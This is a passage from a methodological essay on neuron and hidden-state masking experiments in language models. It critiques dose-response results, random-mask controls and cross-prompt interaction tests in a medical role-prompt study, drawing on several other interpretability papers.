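Zeroing a unit can also miss a real effect of the prompt. Suppose a role line pushes a unit from 3.0 down to 0, and the unit normally favours a wrong letter. Zeroing it under the role prompt changes nothing, since it is already at 0. Writing 3.0 back in restores the support for the wrong letter, which shows what the role line had done. A change score would readily select such a unit, so a mask built from change scores could contain many units on which zero ablation has no effect.

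Accuracy is a bad measure of the neutral swap's effect. If the researcher replaces the whole hidden state at the final token after the last layer, the model outputs exactly what it would have output under the neutral prompt. Liang and colleagues found that role prompts brought no stable gain in accuracy, so in their setting even this complete swap would hardly lower average accuracy. Individual answers might still change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Counting the changed answers is better, as is comparing the shift in the lead on each question with the full difference between the role run and the neutral run.

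Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, ran a similar swap between languages, and their results show how a single score can mislead. In Llama-3.2-1B, they took neurons tied to a language's native script and replaced their activations with their averages from another language. Hindi averages in an English run raised perplexity to 1.5 times its normal value. English averages in a Hindi run lowered it to 0.31 times normal, but the output had switched to fluent English, so the lower perplexity was not an improvement. In the larger Llama-3-8B, ablating the corresponding Hindi neurons instead raised perplexity nearly eightfold.

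### Matching tokens when the prompts differ in length

A zero or an average is a constant, so it can be used at every token. A neutral swap needs a separate value for each token, and the role prompt usually has more tokens than the neutral one. The simplest solution, used by Yavuz, is to intervene only at the last token of the prompt, where both runs are about to produce the answer. This avoids having to align the two prompts, but it doesn't test what the units do at earlier tokens.

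To cover the question as well, the researcher can count backwards from the end.

1. Put the role line or the neutral line first, then a line break, then the question, the options and the answer cue in identical wording. Check that the tokenizer splits this shared part into the same tokens in both prompts.
2. Run the neutral prompt and save the masked units' activations at every shared token.
3. Run the role prompt and overwrite each masked unit at each shared token with the value saved at the same distance from the end.
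4. Leave the tokens of the role line alone, because they have no counterpart in the neutral prompt.

If the neutral line has 20 tokens, the role line 100 and the shared part another 100, the shared part starts at token 21 in the neutral run and token 101 in the role run. Token 101 of the role run then takes its values from token 21 of the neutral run, and so on up to token 200, which takes them from token 120. Copying by position from the start would write activations from the middle of the question into the role line.

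Even with correct alignment, some of the difference between the runs will come from the extra 80 tokens rather than their medical content. One way to check is to pad a second neutral prompt with irrelevant sentences until it is as long as the role line. Liang and colleagues already used non-medical control prompts such as "This is a sentence.", which would only need lengthening. If values from the padded and short prompts have different effects when substituted into the role run, length or filler text is responsible for part of the result.

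All of this assumes that the model gives its answer letter straight after the prompt. If it writes out its reasoning first, the student and neutral runs will soon contain different words, and from then on their tokens will not correspond. The researcher can still swap values within the prompt, but must use constants such as the mean for the generated text.

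## What do dose-response curves and random masks rule out?

A mask may lower accuracy because the masked units matter to the answer under that prompt, because they matter to everything the model does, or because any mask of the same size might do as much harm. Researchers investigate these possibilities by varying the size of the mask and comparing it with random masks. Liang and colleagues did both in the medical role test. Several of the numbers in their dose-response results are hard to explain, although the results look orderly at first.

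### The ablation strengths in the role study

Liang and colleagues zeroed the 3, 5 or 10 per cent of hidden-state coordinates with the highest change scores in each of four, six or eight layers. The table gives accuracy drops as fractions, so 0.457 means 45.7 percentage points. Besides MedQA, they used MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams) and MMLU-Med (the medical parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test).

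| Layers masked | Share masked per layer | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 0.457 | 0.496 | 0.624 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.460 | 0.502 | 0.653 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.493 | 0.543 | 0.704 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.427 | 0.489 | 0.599 |
| 6 | 5% | 0.436 | 0.493 | 0.626 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.731 |
| 8 | 3% | 0.512 | 0.546 | 0.703 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.528 | 0.563 | 0.744 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.547 | 0.574 | 0.757 |

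They call this "a clear dose-response relationship" in which masking more layers, or a larger share of each, consistently does more damage. This holds for the share masked but not for the number of layers. At 3 and 5 per cent, going from four layers to six made the drop smaller on all three exams. On MedQA at 3 per cent, the model lost 38 fewer correct answers out of 1,273 with six layers masked than with four.

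The six highest-scoring layers include the four highest-scoring ones, so the larger mask should contain all of the smaller one. Zeroing two more layers seems to have restored some right answers, which can happen if those layers hold units that push the model away from the right answer. Chance may also contribute, though it would have to shift scores in the same direction on every exam.

The curve is also very flat. Masking 10 per cent of the coordinates in eight layers affects nearly seven times as many coordinates as masking 3 per cent in four layers, but the drop on MedQA is only a fifth larger. Most of the damage must therefore occur at doses below the smallest in the table, for which Liang and colleagues report no results.

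A likely reason for the flatness is that the model had little accuracy left to lose. MMLU-Med questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25. A drop of 0.757 leaves at most 0.243, which is close enough to 0.25 to be chance, but that would require a perfect unmasked score, which no model in this class has. If the unmasked model scored 0.80, the masked one scored 0.043, or about 47 correct answers out of 1,083, compared with about 271 from guessing.

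Losing medical knowledge can't push a model's accuracy that far below chance. Either its replies no longer contained a readable letter, or it systematically avoided the right one. I suspect unreadable replies are the main cause, because Liang and colleagues extract the letter with fixed text patterns and divide correct answers by all questions, so a garbled reply counts as wrong.

The MedQA results suggest the same thing. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, answered 70 to 72 per cent of MedQA questions correctly under the role prompts. A model with that accuracy would fall to about 25 per cent at the smallest dose in the table and about 16 per cent at the largest. So accuracy may already be at guessing level at the smallest dose and fall further from there, in which case the upward trend in the MedQA column mostly reflects increasingly garbled replies.

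The table also conflicts with the accuracy drops that Liang and colleagues report when they compare roles. They ran that comparison with four layers and 5 per cent masking, where the table gives a MedQA drop of 0.460, but the MedQA drops they report for individual roles in Qwen2.5-32B are all about 0.05. They don't explain the difference. They don't name a model in the table, so the larger figure may come from a smaller, more fragile one, or it may have a misplaced decimal point. They also give 1 per cent as the example masking ratio in their methods section but 5 per cent in their results, which adds to the uncertainty.

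Whether masking can reveal a difference between roles depends on which figure is right. After a drop of 0.05, the model still answers most questions correctly, so one role could lose more accuracy than another. If the drop is 0.46, the model would be near guessing under every role, and the drops would be similar regardless of what the masked units do.

### What a rising curve can show

A drop in accuracy at a single setting may be a fluke. If accuracy falls further as the mask grows, a fluke becomes unlikely, and so does a programming error that leaves the mask without effect. The curve then shows that the mask affects the model, but not that the effect is related to the prompt, because accuracy also falls further as random masks grow.

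In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed increasing numbers of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They count each output of a layer's weight matrices as a neuron, in both the attention and MLP blocks. MATH500 is a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

| Random neurons zeroed | Nominal share | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
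| 0 | 0 | 0.713 | 0.496 |
| 1,408 | 0.1% | 0.705 | 0.478 |
| 4,288 | 0.3% | 0.698 | 0.404 |
| 14,272 | 1% | 0.497 | 0.130 |
| 43,136 | 3% | 0.214 | 0 |
| 144,064 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Prompts played no part in choosing these neurons, yet the damage still grows steadily as more are masked, and it grows faster on some tasks than on others. With 1 per cent masked, the model keeps 70 per cent of its MMLU score but only 26 per cent of its mathematics score, probably because a mathematics solution needs many correct steps in a row. Performance under a role prompt that makes a model reason at greater length could be more fragile for the same reason, and its curve would then be steeper under any mask.

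A researcher needs to compare the curve for the targeted mask with the curve for random masks, and the two differ only at small doses. In the same Llama model, zeroing 90 neurons that Ji and colleagues had selected reduced every score to zero, while zeroing 90 random ones left MMLU at 0.706. At a dose of 10 per cent, random masks also reduce every score to zero, so a test at that dose alone would show no difference between the selected neurons and the rest.

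### Sudden collapse

Some models fail abruptly rather than gradually when they lose a few critical neurons. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of neurons whose loss cripples the model. They found that three can be enough. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 250,000. The damaged model did far worse than that because it confidently predicted wrong tokens.

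In their search, they first add random noise to the vectors of the input tokens 100 times and score each neuron by how far its activation moves on average. Then they zero the top-scoring neurons one by one until perplexity on a 30-token passage has risen at least tenfold. A 70-billion-parameter model that they asked for the capital of France collapsed only when they zeroed the third neuron. The collapse is sudden partly because the procedure stops at whichever neuron takes the model past the threshold, but a tenfold threshold doesn't explain a rise of 20 orders of magnitude.

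The noise score is much like the change score in the role test, but with random noise in place of the role line. It identifies the same critical neurons for any text longer than about ten tokens, so these neurons aren't specific to any prompt. Some of them could easily end up in a role mask because their activations move a lot whenever the input changes.

Comparisons between prompts become unreliable near such a cliff. Suppose the student and resident masks are the same size, but the student mask contains all three critical neurons and the resident mask contains only two because the third just missed the cutoff. The student drop could be very large and the resident drop small, even though the two rankings are almost identical. If both masks contain all three, both drops are very large and equal, and the researcher learns nothing about the other units. A curve with very small steps reveals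 the problem because accuracy falls sharply when one particular unit is masked.

A researcher can also vary the dose more finely by keeping the same set of units and multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues did this in two Qwen2.5 models and also tested factors above 1. Average performance fell steeply after fairly modest changes in either direction when they scaled their selected neurons, but it stayed stable over a much wider range when they scaled the same number of random neurons.

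### Choosing a fair random mask

A random mask should have the same number and type of units as the targeted mask. The number should match within each layer, not only in total, because masks of equal size can do very different damage at different depths.

Researchers more easily forget to control for activation size. Many scores rank active units higher, while a randomly chosen unit often has an activation near 0, so zeroing it changes little. Two masks of 500 units each can therefore disturb the model by very different amounts. To correct for this, a researcher can draw the random units from those whose typical activation is similar to that of the targeted units.

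Comparing a targeted mask with one random mask is not enough, because the targeted mask could do more damage by chance. If targeting made no difference, the targeted mask would still do more damage than all $K$ random masks with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 17 per cent for five random masks and just under 5 per cent for 20.

More draws also reveal rare disasters. Suppose each of four masked layers contains two massive activations, the extremely large hidden-state values whose loss cripples some models. A random 5 per cent mask, drawn separately in each layer, hits at least one of the eight with probability

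$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34.$$

If masking a single massive coordinate did serious harm, two in three random masks would appear harmless and the other would severely damage the model's performance. The average would describe neither outcome, so researchers should report the result for each mask. Matching masks by activation size doesn't help, because no other coordinate in the layer has an activation close to that of a massive one. It is better to exclude massive coordinates from all masks and test them separately.

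Liang and colleagues drew random coordinates in the same proportion and from the same range of layers as the role mask, but they don't match activation size or give the number of draws. They planned to treat a significantly larger drop under the role mask than under the random masks as evidence that its units matter to the role. They plot both kinds of drop but never discuss how the two compare. Without that comparison, the 5-point drops in the role test could be ordinary damage from losing 5 per cent of the coordinates in four layers.

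### Why each prompt needs its own random runs

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* shows why it can be misleading to run the random masks only once, under the neutral prompt, and subtract the result from every role's drop, though this would save time. The study's models were small, with 12 layers, and learned English alongside one of 15 other languages. They had to give a grammatical English sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version of it. In the primed condition, a translation of the grammatical sentence into the other language came first.

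For each condition, the study selected the 5 per cent of units that responded most reliably to grammatical sentences. Without the prime, zeroing the selected attention and MLP units lowered accuracy by 3 per cent, while zeroing random ones lowered it by less than 1 per cent, so most of the drop was specific to the selected units. With hidden-state coordinates, the type of unit in the role test, the selected and random masks lowered accuracy by practically the same amount. A researcher who had masked only the selected coordinates could have mistaken the drop for a loss of grammatical knowledge.

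The prime changed these baselines. With it, zeroing the selected hidden-state coordinates lowered accuracy by nearly 5 per cent, and zeroing random coordinates also lowered accuracy more than it had without the prime. But in models first exposed to English late in training, zeroing random attention units under the prime slightly raised accuracy, as did zeroing random attention and MLP units together.

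The study attributes the greater damage from hidden-state masks to a shift in where the model processes grammar. Under the prime, the selected units lie mostly in the last layers, which leaves few later layers to compensate for the loss. That may be right, but the study doesn't report whether its random masks are distributed across layers in the same way. If they aren't, part of the gap between selected and random units under the prime comes from the difference between masking late layers and masking other layers.

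For two role prompts, the quantity to compare is the excess of the targeted drop over the average random drop *under the same prompt*:

$$E_P(M) = D_P(M) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_P(R_k),$$

where $R_1, \dots, R_K$ are the matched random masks. With invented numbers, equal drops can conceal very different excesses.

| Accuracy drop, in points | Student prompt | Resident prompt |
|---|---|---|
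| Targeted mask | 6 | 6 |
| Random masks, average | 1 | 5 |
| Excess | 5 | 1 |

Here the student mask contains units that matter much more than most. The resident mask does barely more damage than a random one, so the resident prompt just makes the model more sensitive to losing units in general. Different drops can also correspond to the same excess over random masks. If the two prompts' masks cause drops of 6 and 10 points, and random masks cause average drops of 1 and 5, the excess is 5 points for both prompts.

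### Twenty random masks in an audio study

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful use of random masks among these studies. The researchers gave audio-language models, which accept both speech and text, recordings or transcripts of older adults describing a picture, and asked whether each speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They then selected the 0.5 per cent of MLP neurons whose activation frequency differed most between the two groups, using only speakers whom the model had classified confidently and correctly. They built one mask for each answer and each form of input, such as speech alone or speech with a transcript, for a total of 24 masks across five models.

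For every targeted mask they drew 20 random ones with the same number of neurons in each layer. They then computed

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{y}}{s_y\sqrt{1 + 1/K}},$$

where $x$ is the effect of the targeted mask and $\bar{y}$ and $s_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $K$ random effects. For example, if a targeted mask costs 6 points and 20 random masks cost 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, then $t$ is 2.6 and the probability of a result this extreme by chance is about 2 per cent. With the same figures from only five random masks, it is about 7 per cent. The formula assumes that the random effects follow a normal distribution, which would fail badly in the case of rare disasters described above.

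This test treats the masks as the sample, while McNemar's test, which Liang and colleagues used to compare roles, treats the questions as the sample. McNemar's test can establish that one particular mask causes more wrong answers than another, but not how masks chosen by a score generally compare with masks chosen at random.

Zhao and colleagues required each mask to pass on two measures, the average probability of the answer "impaired" and its log-odds, and corrected for the number of masks. Seven of the 24 masks passed. One of them, in the model Kimi-Audio, turned 88 per cent of the correct "healthy" answers into "impaired", against 16 per cent for random masks. For the eight masks with the largest effects, they also masked random neurons with similar activation statistics, and six of the original masks still had clearly larger effects.

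The researchers also asked the models an unrelated question about the same recordings, whether the speaker was male or female. The four strongest masks left those answers unchanged. Masks selected for the gender question changed them strongly, so masking can affect these answers. Together, these controls make it very likely that the four masks affect the health judgement specifically.

Masks selected using speech alone also changed the models' judgements when the models received only a transcript, again by more than random masks did, so the masks were not specific to the form of input. A researcher who had compared them only with random masks might have wrongly concluded that the masked neurons were specific to speech.

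The effect was also narrower than the number of changed answers suggests. For the four strongest masks, 61 to 91 per cent of the change in log-odds came from a shift towards one answer that was equal for all speakers. The models still ranked the speakers by impairment in much the same order. Similarly, a mask that only makes a model prefer the letter A would lower its accuracy on a medical exam, with little or no loss of medical knowledge.

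### Neurons that beat every random mask

Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that matter to everything a model does. They gave each model a general knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. In each block of each layer they kept the neurons with the highest average activation under all four prompts, ranked them, and zeroed the top of the list. They call the resulting sets keystone neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 1,077, less than 0.1 per cent of all neurons in either model.

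Zeroing these neurons brought accuracy to zero on all four kinds of task in every model tested. Ji and colleagues then tried to reproduce the drop with other masks of the same size: random neurons from the whole model, random neurons from one type of weight matrix at a time, and the neurons with the largest weights.

| Neurons zeroed | Llama, MMLU | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
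| None | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.757 | 0.748 |
| Random | 0.706 | 0.486 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Random, one matrix type | 0.702–0.718 | 0.450–0.498 | 0.740–0.795 | 0.628–0.764 |
| Largest weights | 0.676 | 0.295 | 0.452 | 0.108 |
| Keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking the neurons with the largest weights did considerable harm, particularly in Qwen, so large weights may account for some of the damage. But none of the alternative masks brought accuracy near zero, and random masks needed about 144,000 neurons to match the effect of masking 90 keystone neurons in Llama. Changing the replacement value made no difference either. Llama's accuracy stayed at zero when Ji and colleagues set each masked neuron to its average activation from one of the four prompts. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, replacing massive activations with their averages did no harm.

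The mask passes the usual tests even though it can't be specific to any prompt, since it includes only neurons that are highly active under four very different ones. It outperforms random masks of the same size, random masks from the same kind of matrix, and random masks over a thousand times larger. When Ji and colleagues repeated the selection with five non-overlapping sets of prompts, the average overlap between the resulting masks ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across models.

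Beating random masks shows that the selected units matter more than most units, but it doesn't show what they matter for. Suppose a researcher ranks units by their activation under the student prompt. The keystone neurons would be near the top, and the mask would do more damage than every random mask. The resident prompt would produce nearly the same mask and the same collapse. These results wouldn't show that the masked units are specific to the student role, or that the two roles share a pathway to the answer, because the model also needs the keystone neurons to write a Python function.

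A score of 0 on MMLU is far below chance, since each question has four options. The sample prompts require a final line in a fixed format, so a model that can no longer produce that line scores zero even if it can still identify the right answer. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the keystone neurons raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5. The model could still predict ordinary text fairly well while scoring zero on every task, so the zeros don't prove that it had lost all its abilities.

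### A protocol for the role test

A better version of the role test would need smaller masks, more random ones and a closer look at the replies.

1. Start with a few units and increase the dose in small steps, so that each mask contains the previous one. Stop when random masks bring accuracy close to guessing, because the targeted and random curves can no longer differ much after that.
2. At each dose, draw at least 20 random masks matched by layer, unit type and activation size. Run the targeted mask and all the random ones under both role prompts. Using the same random masks for both roles ensures that any difference between the random curves comes from the prompts.
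3. Plot the targeted and random curves together for each role, and compare the excess damage only at doses where the model still answers well above guessing level. If a curve jumps at one unit, repeat the test without that unit.
4. Report the share of replies that contain a readable letter, and how often each letter occurs. Reading the probabilities of the four letters directly avoids the need to parse a reply, but it always yields an answer, even from a broken model. In that case, record how much probability the four letters receive in total.
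5. Give the masked model an unrelated task in the same format, such as four-option geography questions after the same role line. Run the random masks on it too.

The share of readable replies can completely change what a result means. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly without the mask and 200 with it. If all 1,000 masked replies contain a letter, the model is doing slightly worse than guessing. If only 240 do, the model is right in 83 per cent of those replies, and the mask has mainly damaged its ability to reply. That rules out guessing, but 83 per cent is not a fair estimate of what the model still knows, because the readable replies may belong to the easier questions.

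The unrelated task also needs random-mask controls, because random damage can look selective. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 random neurons left MMLU accuracy nearly unchanged, at 0.824 against 0.821, but cut MATH500 accuracy from 0.942 to 0.638. If a search for mathematics neurons had selected those neurons, the result would have seemed to confirm that they were specific to mathematics. Geography questions in the exam's format are a better comparison than mathematics problems because they require the same kind of answer and differ mainly in the knowledge needed.

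With five doses, 21 masks and two roles, the protocol takes 210 runs through the exam, or about 267,000 questions for MedQA. That is practical if the model answers with a single letter, and a few hundred questions would be enough for a first look at the curves. If the student mask does clear excess damage on the medical exam and none on geography, its units matter to medical questions under the student prompt. They may matter just as much under the resident prompt, which the researcher can test only by applying the student mask there.

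## What does masking across prompts show?

A mask selected under the student prompt may contain units that matter just as much under the resident prompt. To find out, a researcher runs each prompt twice, once with its own mask and once with the other prompt's mask. Call the student prompt A and the resident prompt B, and call their masks $M_A$ and $M_B$. The design produces four accuracy drops, which combine into one number, the interaction:

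$$I = \underbrace{D_A(M_A) + D_B(M_B)}_{\text{own masks}} - \underbrace{\left[D_A(M_B) + D_B(M_A)\right]}_{\text{swapped masks}}.$$

If each mask contains units that the model relies on only under that mask's own prompt, swapped masks do less damage than matched ones and the interaction is positive. Here are three invented cases, in percentage points.

| | Prompt A, mask A | Prompt B, mask B | Prompt A, mask B | Prompt B, mask A | Interaction |
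|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pathways | 12 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Mask A is stronger | 12 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Prompt A is more fragile | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

A mask that does more damage under every prompt can look specific to one prompt if only that prompt is tested. Suppose mask A, made from the student prompt, includes a neuron that the model uses for every task. It lowers the score by 12 points under either prompt, while mask B, made from the resident prompt, lowers it by 5. Under the student prompt alone, mask A would seem specific because it does more than twice the damage of mask B. Testing the resident prompt too would show that it isn't, because mask A also lowers the score by 12 points there.

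A fragile prompt can mislead in the same way. If either mask lowers the student prompt's score by 10 points and the resident prompt's by 4, a researcher who applied only mask A might conclude from the larger drop that the units it masks belong to the student pathway.

The four masked runs are enough to compute the interaction, because unmasked accuracy cancels out. The average drops from random masks also cancel if both targeted masks use the same random masks as controls. Random masks are still necessary, because an interaction of 0 means little if neither targeted mask does more damage than a random one.

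The interaction assumes that the strength of a mask and the fragility of a prompt add up, but they might multiply instead. Suppose that under the resident prompt, mask A (the student prompt's mask) causes a 6-point drop and mask B (the resident prompt's mask) causes a 3-point drop, and that the student prompt doubles every drop. The prompts' own masks then cause drops of 12 and 3 points, and the swapped masks cause drops of 6 points each. The interaction is 3 even though neither mask is specific to a prompt. If the strengths of the two masks were reversed, the interaction would be −3, which could hide a real effect.

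A stricter criterion avoids this problem. Under each prompt, its own mask should do more damage than the other mask:

$$D_A(M_A) > D_A(M_B) \quad \text{and} \quad D_B(M_B) > D_B(M_A).$$

Multiplying strength by fragility can't produce both inequalities, because one requires mask A to be stronger and the other requires mask B to be stronger.

With more than two roles, a researcher can also test whether the pattern is stronger than expected by chance. Five roles and five masks give 25 drops, five of which come from pairing a role with its own mask. The researcher averages those five, then reassigns the masks to the roles at random and averages again. Every reassignment uses each mask once and each prompt once, so a strong mask or a fragile prompt contributes to every average. Five masks allow 120 assignments, and if the true assignment gives the largest average, the p-value is 1/120, or about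 0.8 per cent. Two masks allow only two assignments, which is too few for this test.

Liang and colleagues swapped the medical student and resident masks and found no significant difference (p = 0.317 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.362 in the 32-billion-parameter model). This result would be expected if the two roles shared a pathway, but it could also have a less interesting explanation.

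### When the two masks are nearly the same

If the two masks contain the same units, the model performs the same computation on a given prompt with either mask, so $D_A(M_A) = D_A(M_B)$, $D_B(M_B) = D_B(M_A)$, and the interaction is 0. This would be true even if the student and resident prompts used completely different pathways, as long as the masks did not capture the difference.

Masks that are similar but not identical have nearly the same problem. Two masks of 1,000 units with an overlap of 0.9 share about 947 units, so swapping them replaces only about 53 units with 53 others. The swap would have a visible effect only if those units mattered a great deal.

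Liang and colleagues' selection method is likely to produce similar masks for different roles, because it compares every role with the same neutral prompt. GPT-4o wrote all the role prompts, and the student and resident prompts differ from the neutral prompt in many of the same ways, including their length, their medical vocabulary and the fact that they assign a role.

Four invented units show the consequence. Suppose each mask takes the two units whose activation changes most from the neutral prompt.

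| | Neutral | Student | Resident | Student change | Resident change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | **5.0** | **5.2** |
| Unit 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | **3.0** | **2.9** |
| Unit 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both masks consist of units 1 and 2, which respond to any medical role. Neither mask includes units 3 and 4, the only units that respond to one role and not the other. The cross-prompt test would give an interaction of 0 without masking any unit that distinguishes a student from a resident.

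A better method subtracts one role's change score from the other's:

$$s_u = |a_u^A - a_u^0| - |a_u^B - a_u^0|.$$

The student mask takes the units with the highest positive values, such as unit 3, and the resident mask takes those with the most negative values, such as unit 4, so the masks have no units in common. The same subtraction works with attribution scores.

Masking the units selected this way may do no more damage than masking random units. That would show that the units that respond most differently to the two roles hardly affect accuracy. This is a more informative negative result than one from two copies of the same mask.

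### How much overlap is a lot?

Researchers should report the mask overlap next to the interaction, but the number needs something to compare it with. If two masks each contain a share $p$ of the units in the same layers, chosen independently at random, the expected overlap is approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

For two 5 per cent masks this is about 0.026. For two 1 per cent masks it is about 0.005.

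Almost any pair of real masks will exceed this level, because some units respond to nearly every change in the text. Overlap with the mask for an irrelevant prompt of the same length is a more demanding baseline. If the student mask has an overlap of 0.80 with the resident mask and 0.75 with the mask for a paragraph about gardening, most of the similarity between the two roles is unrelated to medicine.

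An overlap of 1 is also the wrong upper limit, because even two masks for the *same* prompt differ when a researcher selects them on different questions. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) measured how much they differ in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using language models that grade texts, for example by rating from 1 to 5 how grammatical a sentence is. For each model and task, they scored the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks by their estimated effect on the rating. Ten times, they randomly split the examples into two halves, selected the top 100 connections on each half, and computed the overlap.

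The average split-half overlap, which is the ceiling for overlap between two prompts' circuits, ranged from 22 to 78 per cent, while random selections overlapped by less than 7 per cent. For grammaticality, the ceiling was 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B but only 35 per cent in Gemma-3-12B. An overlap of 35 per cent between two prompts' circuits would therefore be at the ceiling in Gemma but less than half of it in Qwen. Rewording the instruction mostly left the overlap near the ceiling.

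The ceiling also depends on how many examples the researcher uses. Feldhus and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B rate restaurant and shop reviews, and found a split-half overlap of 22 per cent with 145 pairs of examples and about 47 per cent with 500. A low ceiling may mean that there is too little data to select a stable mask.

One way to combine the two limits is

$$J_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{J_{AB} - J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{split-half}} - J_{\text{chance}}}.$$

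With 5 per cent masks, an overlap of 0.45 between two roles gives an adjusted overlap of 0.89 if the split-half overlap is 0.50, but only 0.49 if it is 0.90. To make the comparison fair, the researcher should select the student mask on one half of the questions and the resident mask on the other. Masks selected on the same questions would share the effects of incidental vocabulary in those questions, which the split-half masks don't.

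Liang and colleagues describe a "high overlap in cognitive pathways", but they infer the overlap from the similar accuracy drops and don't report how many units their masks share. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the swap exchanged hundreds of units or almost none.

### Masking the shared and exclusive units separately

The units in two overlapping masks fall into three sets: those in both masks, those only in the student mask, and those only in the resident mask. Masking each set separately under both prompts gives six drops in performance. If two masks of 1,000 units share 900, the three sets contain 900, 100 and 100 units.

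| Units masked | Number | Drop under student prompt | Drop under resident prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 900 | 30 | 31 |
| Student-only | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Resident-only | 100 | 1 | 5 |

If the drops add up, the full student mask costs 34 points under its own prompt and 31 under the resident prompt. The full resident mask costs 36 points under its own prompt and 31 under the student prompt. All four drops look alike, and a researcher might well report a shared pathway. But the exclusive units clearly behave differently under the two prompts, and they account for the whole interaction:

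$$(34 + 36) - (31 + 31) = (4 + 5) - (1 + 0) = 8.$$

The shared units cancel out when the accuracy drops are additive, but in practice they can hide the interaction. If masking the shared units alone reduces the model to guessing, the full masks can't lower accuracy any further, and all four drops will be about equal. Masking only the exclusive units leaves the model accurate enough for their effect to be visible.

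With this cutoff, a unit can count as student-only even if it ranks almost the same under both prompts, such as 999th under the student prompt and 1,001st under the resident prompt. A researcher can exclude such units by requiring a clear gap between the ranks. For instance, a student-only unit might have to rank in the top 5 per cent under the student prompt and outside the top 20 per cent under the resident prompt. Keeping only units that meet this condition on both halves of the questions also helps.

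Each set needs its own random control because the sets usually differ in size. In the example, masking the shared units does more damage partly because there are nine times as many of them. Masking random samples of 100 shared units would show whether they also matter more per unit.

Feldhus and colleagues divided their circuits in this way to compare two answer formats. The model judged the same examples with both prompts, but one prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and the other for a category such as "yes" or "no". For grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits together contained 17 attention heads. Three were in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit, and five only in the yes-or-no circuit.

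They then tested whether the shared part serves only judgement by zeroing it while the model answered factual questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78 to 48 per cent, while zeroing random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks reduced it to about 20 per cent. The shared part therefore mattered less to clinical knowledge than an average random set. In Gemma-3-12B it mattered more, as accuracy fell from 79 to 18 per cent with the shared part zeroed and to about 56 per cent with random sets. A role study could run the same check by zeroing the units that the student and resident masks share while the model answers geography questions in the exam's format.

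The random controls are not very precise because they come from only three draws. In Qwen2.5-14B, clinical accuracy under these controls averaged 63 per cent with a standard deviation of 31 points, which suggests that at least one draw masked critical neurons while another did little harm.

### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani ran the cross-masking test on six tasks instead of two prompts. They scored each unit on 1,000 questions per task by estimating the effect of swapping its activation between a question and an altered version with a different answer. For each question, they kept the top 10 per cent of units. A task's mask consisted of the units kept for at least half of its questions. They measured accuracy drops on 200 other questions.

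Their matched control draws random units from outside the mask, with the same number of each type. Matching by type matters when the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4 per cent of these components but make up to 41 per cent of a mask. A random set drawn without regard to type would be almost all heads, so the comparison would mostly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

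For each task they compute a specificity gap, which is the drop from the task's own mask minus the average drop from the other tasks' masks:

$$G_A = D_A(M_A) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A} D_A(M_B),$$

where $k$ is the number of tasks. A single gap can mislead in the same way as running only one prompt, because a strong mask produces a large gap for its own task. Averaging over all tasks removes this problem. With two tasks, the two gaps add up to exactly the interaction, and with more tasks the average gap is half the average interaction over all pairs.

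The gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points for single neurons therefore correspond to average interactions of about 59 and 54 points. For whole components, the gaps of 0.7 and 5.4 points correspond to interactions of about 1 and 11 points. Yet the component masks did clearly more damage than the matched random sets on five of the six tasks, so the random control alone would have suggested that most tasks have their own circuit.

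The overlaps explain much of the contrast. With the scoring method that gave the gap of 0.7, component masks for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six masks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Swapping component masks between tasks therefore leaves many of the same components switched off, so similar drops are unsurprising. Neuron masks for different tasks barely overlapped, except for the easy and hard versions of the same science exam.

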